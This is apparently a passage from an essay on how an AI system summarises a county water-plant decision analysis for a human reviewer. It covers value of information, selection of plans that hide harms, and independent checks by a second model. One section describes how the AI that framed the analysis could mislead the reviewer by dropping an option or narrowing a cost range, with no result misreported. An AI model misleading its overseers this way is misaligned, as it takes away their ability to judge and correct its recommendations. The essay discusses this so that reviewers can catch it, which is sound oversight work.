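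Suppose the system estimates a 5 percent chance that she would count moving the graves as a loss of $100 million, and a 95 percent chance that she wouldn't mind. Plant A is still better on average, by 10 − 0.05 × 100 = $5 million. If the system asks and she does mind, the county switches to B and avoids a net loss of $90 million. Asking is therefore worth 0.05 × 90 = $4.5 million, which is more than learning A's construction cost is worth, and the question takes only one line of the summary.

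This fails if the system gives no weight to the possibility that she would mind. Eli, a commenter on an AI safety forum, warns that if the system's picture of human preferences lacks something important, a plan with an abhorrent element can rank highly and nobody will flag it. He suggests having large teams explore a plan's consequences in simulation, and preferring plans that people can reverse.

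A thorough search for the best plan makes the danger worse. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 plans and recommends the one with the highest score, and the scores of the sound plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $5 million. Ten of the drafts score $15 million higher on average because they save money by doing harm that the value measure leaves out. Those ten are only 1 percent of the drafts, but the draft with the highest score has about a 97 percent chance of being one of them. This can happen without the system intending any harm. If it drafted only two plans, and each had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of recommending a harmful one would be at most 2 percent.

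### When the system also wrote the analysis

The system that recommends plant A also chose the options, the equations and the ranges, so it could mislead the reviewer without misreporting any result. If it left out plant C, A would look like the best plant available. If it halved the width of the range for A's construction cost, it could correctly report that no single input in its model changes the choice.

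One objection is that human consultants are in the same position, since McNamee and Celona's teams also framed the decision, built the model and collected the ranges. The best reply is that a second analysis should cost much less from an AI system than from another team of consultants, so the county can now afford one.

A second analysis helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two systems each miss a certain kind of error 20 percent of the time, independently, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they always miss it in the same cases, both will miss it 20 percent of the time. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet and Qwen, which come from different developers, had to judge how far to trust a source. All four responded to whether the source's methods sounded rigorous, but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible, and reasoning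 at length before answering didn't correct this. Two such systems could agree on a cost estimate that contains impossible numbers.

The second system should therefore come from a different developer and start from the county's original problem, without seeing the first system's options or ranges. A short program or a human engineer should check the arithmetic, since neither has those models' blind spot.

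### The county's summary in three lines, then in eight

A system that worked only from plant A's tornado diagram might give the reviewer this:

1. Build plant A, which is worth $50 million in the base case.
2. Demand for water could move that value anywhere from $20 million to $80 million.
3. A's construction cost could move it anywhere from $34 million to $66 million.

Each line is correct, and the two inputs account for 99 percent of the uncertainty shown in the diagram. But the summary would lead the reviewer to think that the choice between A and B depends on demand, when demand can't affect it. She might pay for a study of demand and still build the wrong plant.

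The fuller version below includes the 2 percent chance that plant A contaminates the water.

| Line | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Build plant B, which is worth $40 million on average. |
| Best rival | Plant A is worth $38 million on average. |
| Rare severe event | A has a 2 percent chance of contaminating the water, at a cost of $600 million. B has no such risk. |
| Thresholds | A is better if the chance of contamination is below about 1.7 percent, or if A's construction cost is more than $2 million below its central value. |
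| Worst pair | If A's construction cost and B's resale value are both low, B is worth $22 million less than A. |
| Inputs left off | Learning A's upkeep and the demand for water would be worth at most $2 million for the choice between A and B. |
| Omitted options | An official rejected plant C because of its location. It would be worth about $60 million. Nobody has studied mending leaks. |
| Outside the value measure | Building A would mean moving 200 graves. |

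The recommendation has changed from A to B, and the line about omitted options suggests that neither may be the best choice. The new version still takes only a minute or two to read.

The system has to include the rare event before it calculates the other lines. Including contamination moves the threshold for construction cost from $10 million above the central value to $2 million below it. A reviewer given the old threshold with the new recommendation would misjudge which bids for plant A should change her mind.

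### What the reviewer can check

The reviewer can check some of these lines with new runs of the same model, as long as she or someone she trusts does them. She needs a second model or outside evidence to check the others.

| Line | New runs of the same model | A second, independently built model |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival | Confirms the ranking of the listed options | Shows whether the ranking depends on the first model's equations |
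| Thresholds | Confirms them with one run at each threshold | Shows whether other equations move them |
| Worst pair | Finds it by trying every pair | May reveal an interaction that the first model lacks |
| Rare severe event | Shows how much a listed event would cost | May include an event that the first model lacks |
| Inputs left off | Confirms the limit for the ranges given | May give wider ranges, if it uses different experts or records |
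| Omitted options | Can't reveal them | May propose them, if its builder hasn't seen the first list |
| Outside the value measure | Can't reveal it | May list other effects, but can't settle how much people mind |

The line on thresholds is the easiest to check. If the reviewer lowers A's construction cost by $2 million and the plants don't come out equal, the summary is wrong. Checking pairs of inputs takes more runs. The four ordinary inputs form six pairs, each with four combinations of high and low values, so they take 24 runs. A model with 60 inputs would need 7,080 runs, which is still quick for a spreadsheet.

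If the two models disagree, the reviewer can have their builders trace the difference to an equation, a range or an option. For example, if the second model puts A ahead by $4 million only because it assumes a 1 percent chance of contamination instead of 2 percent, she knows which figure to investigate. She can't learn the true chance from either model and needs the records of similar plants, though 50 records without contamination would not be enough to settle whether it is 1 or 2 percent.

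The people who would live with the plan are better placed to check the last line. Relatives of those buried at plant A's site can tell the county how much they mind, and residents might name effects that neither system listed. The reviewer can give them time by first approving only the steps that the county can undo, such as surveys and requests for bids, and delaying irreversible ones, such as moving the graves.
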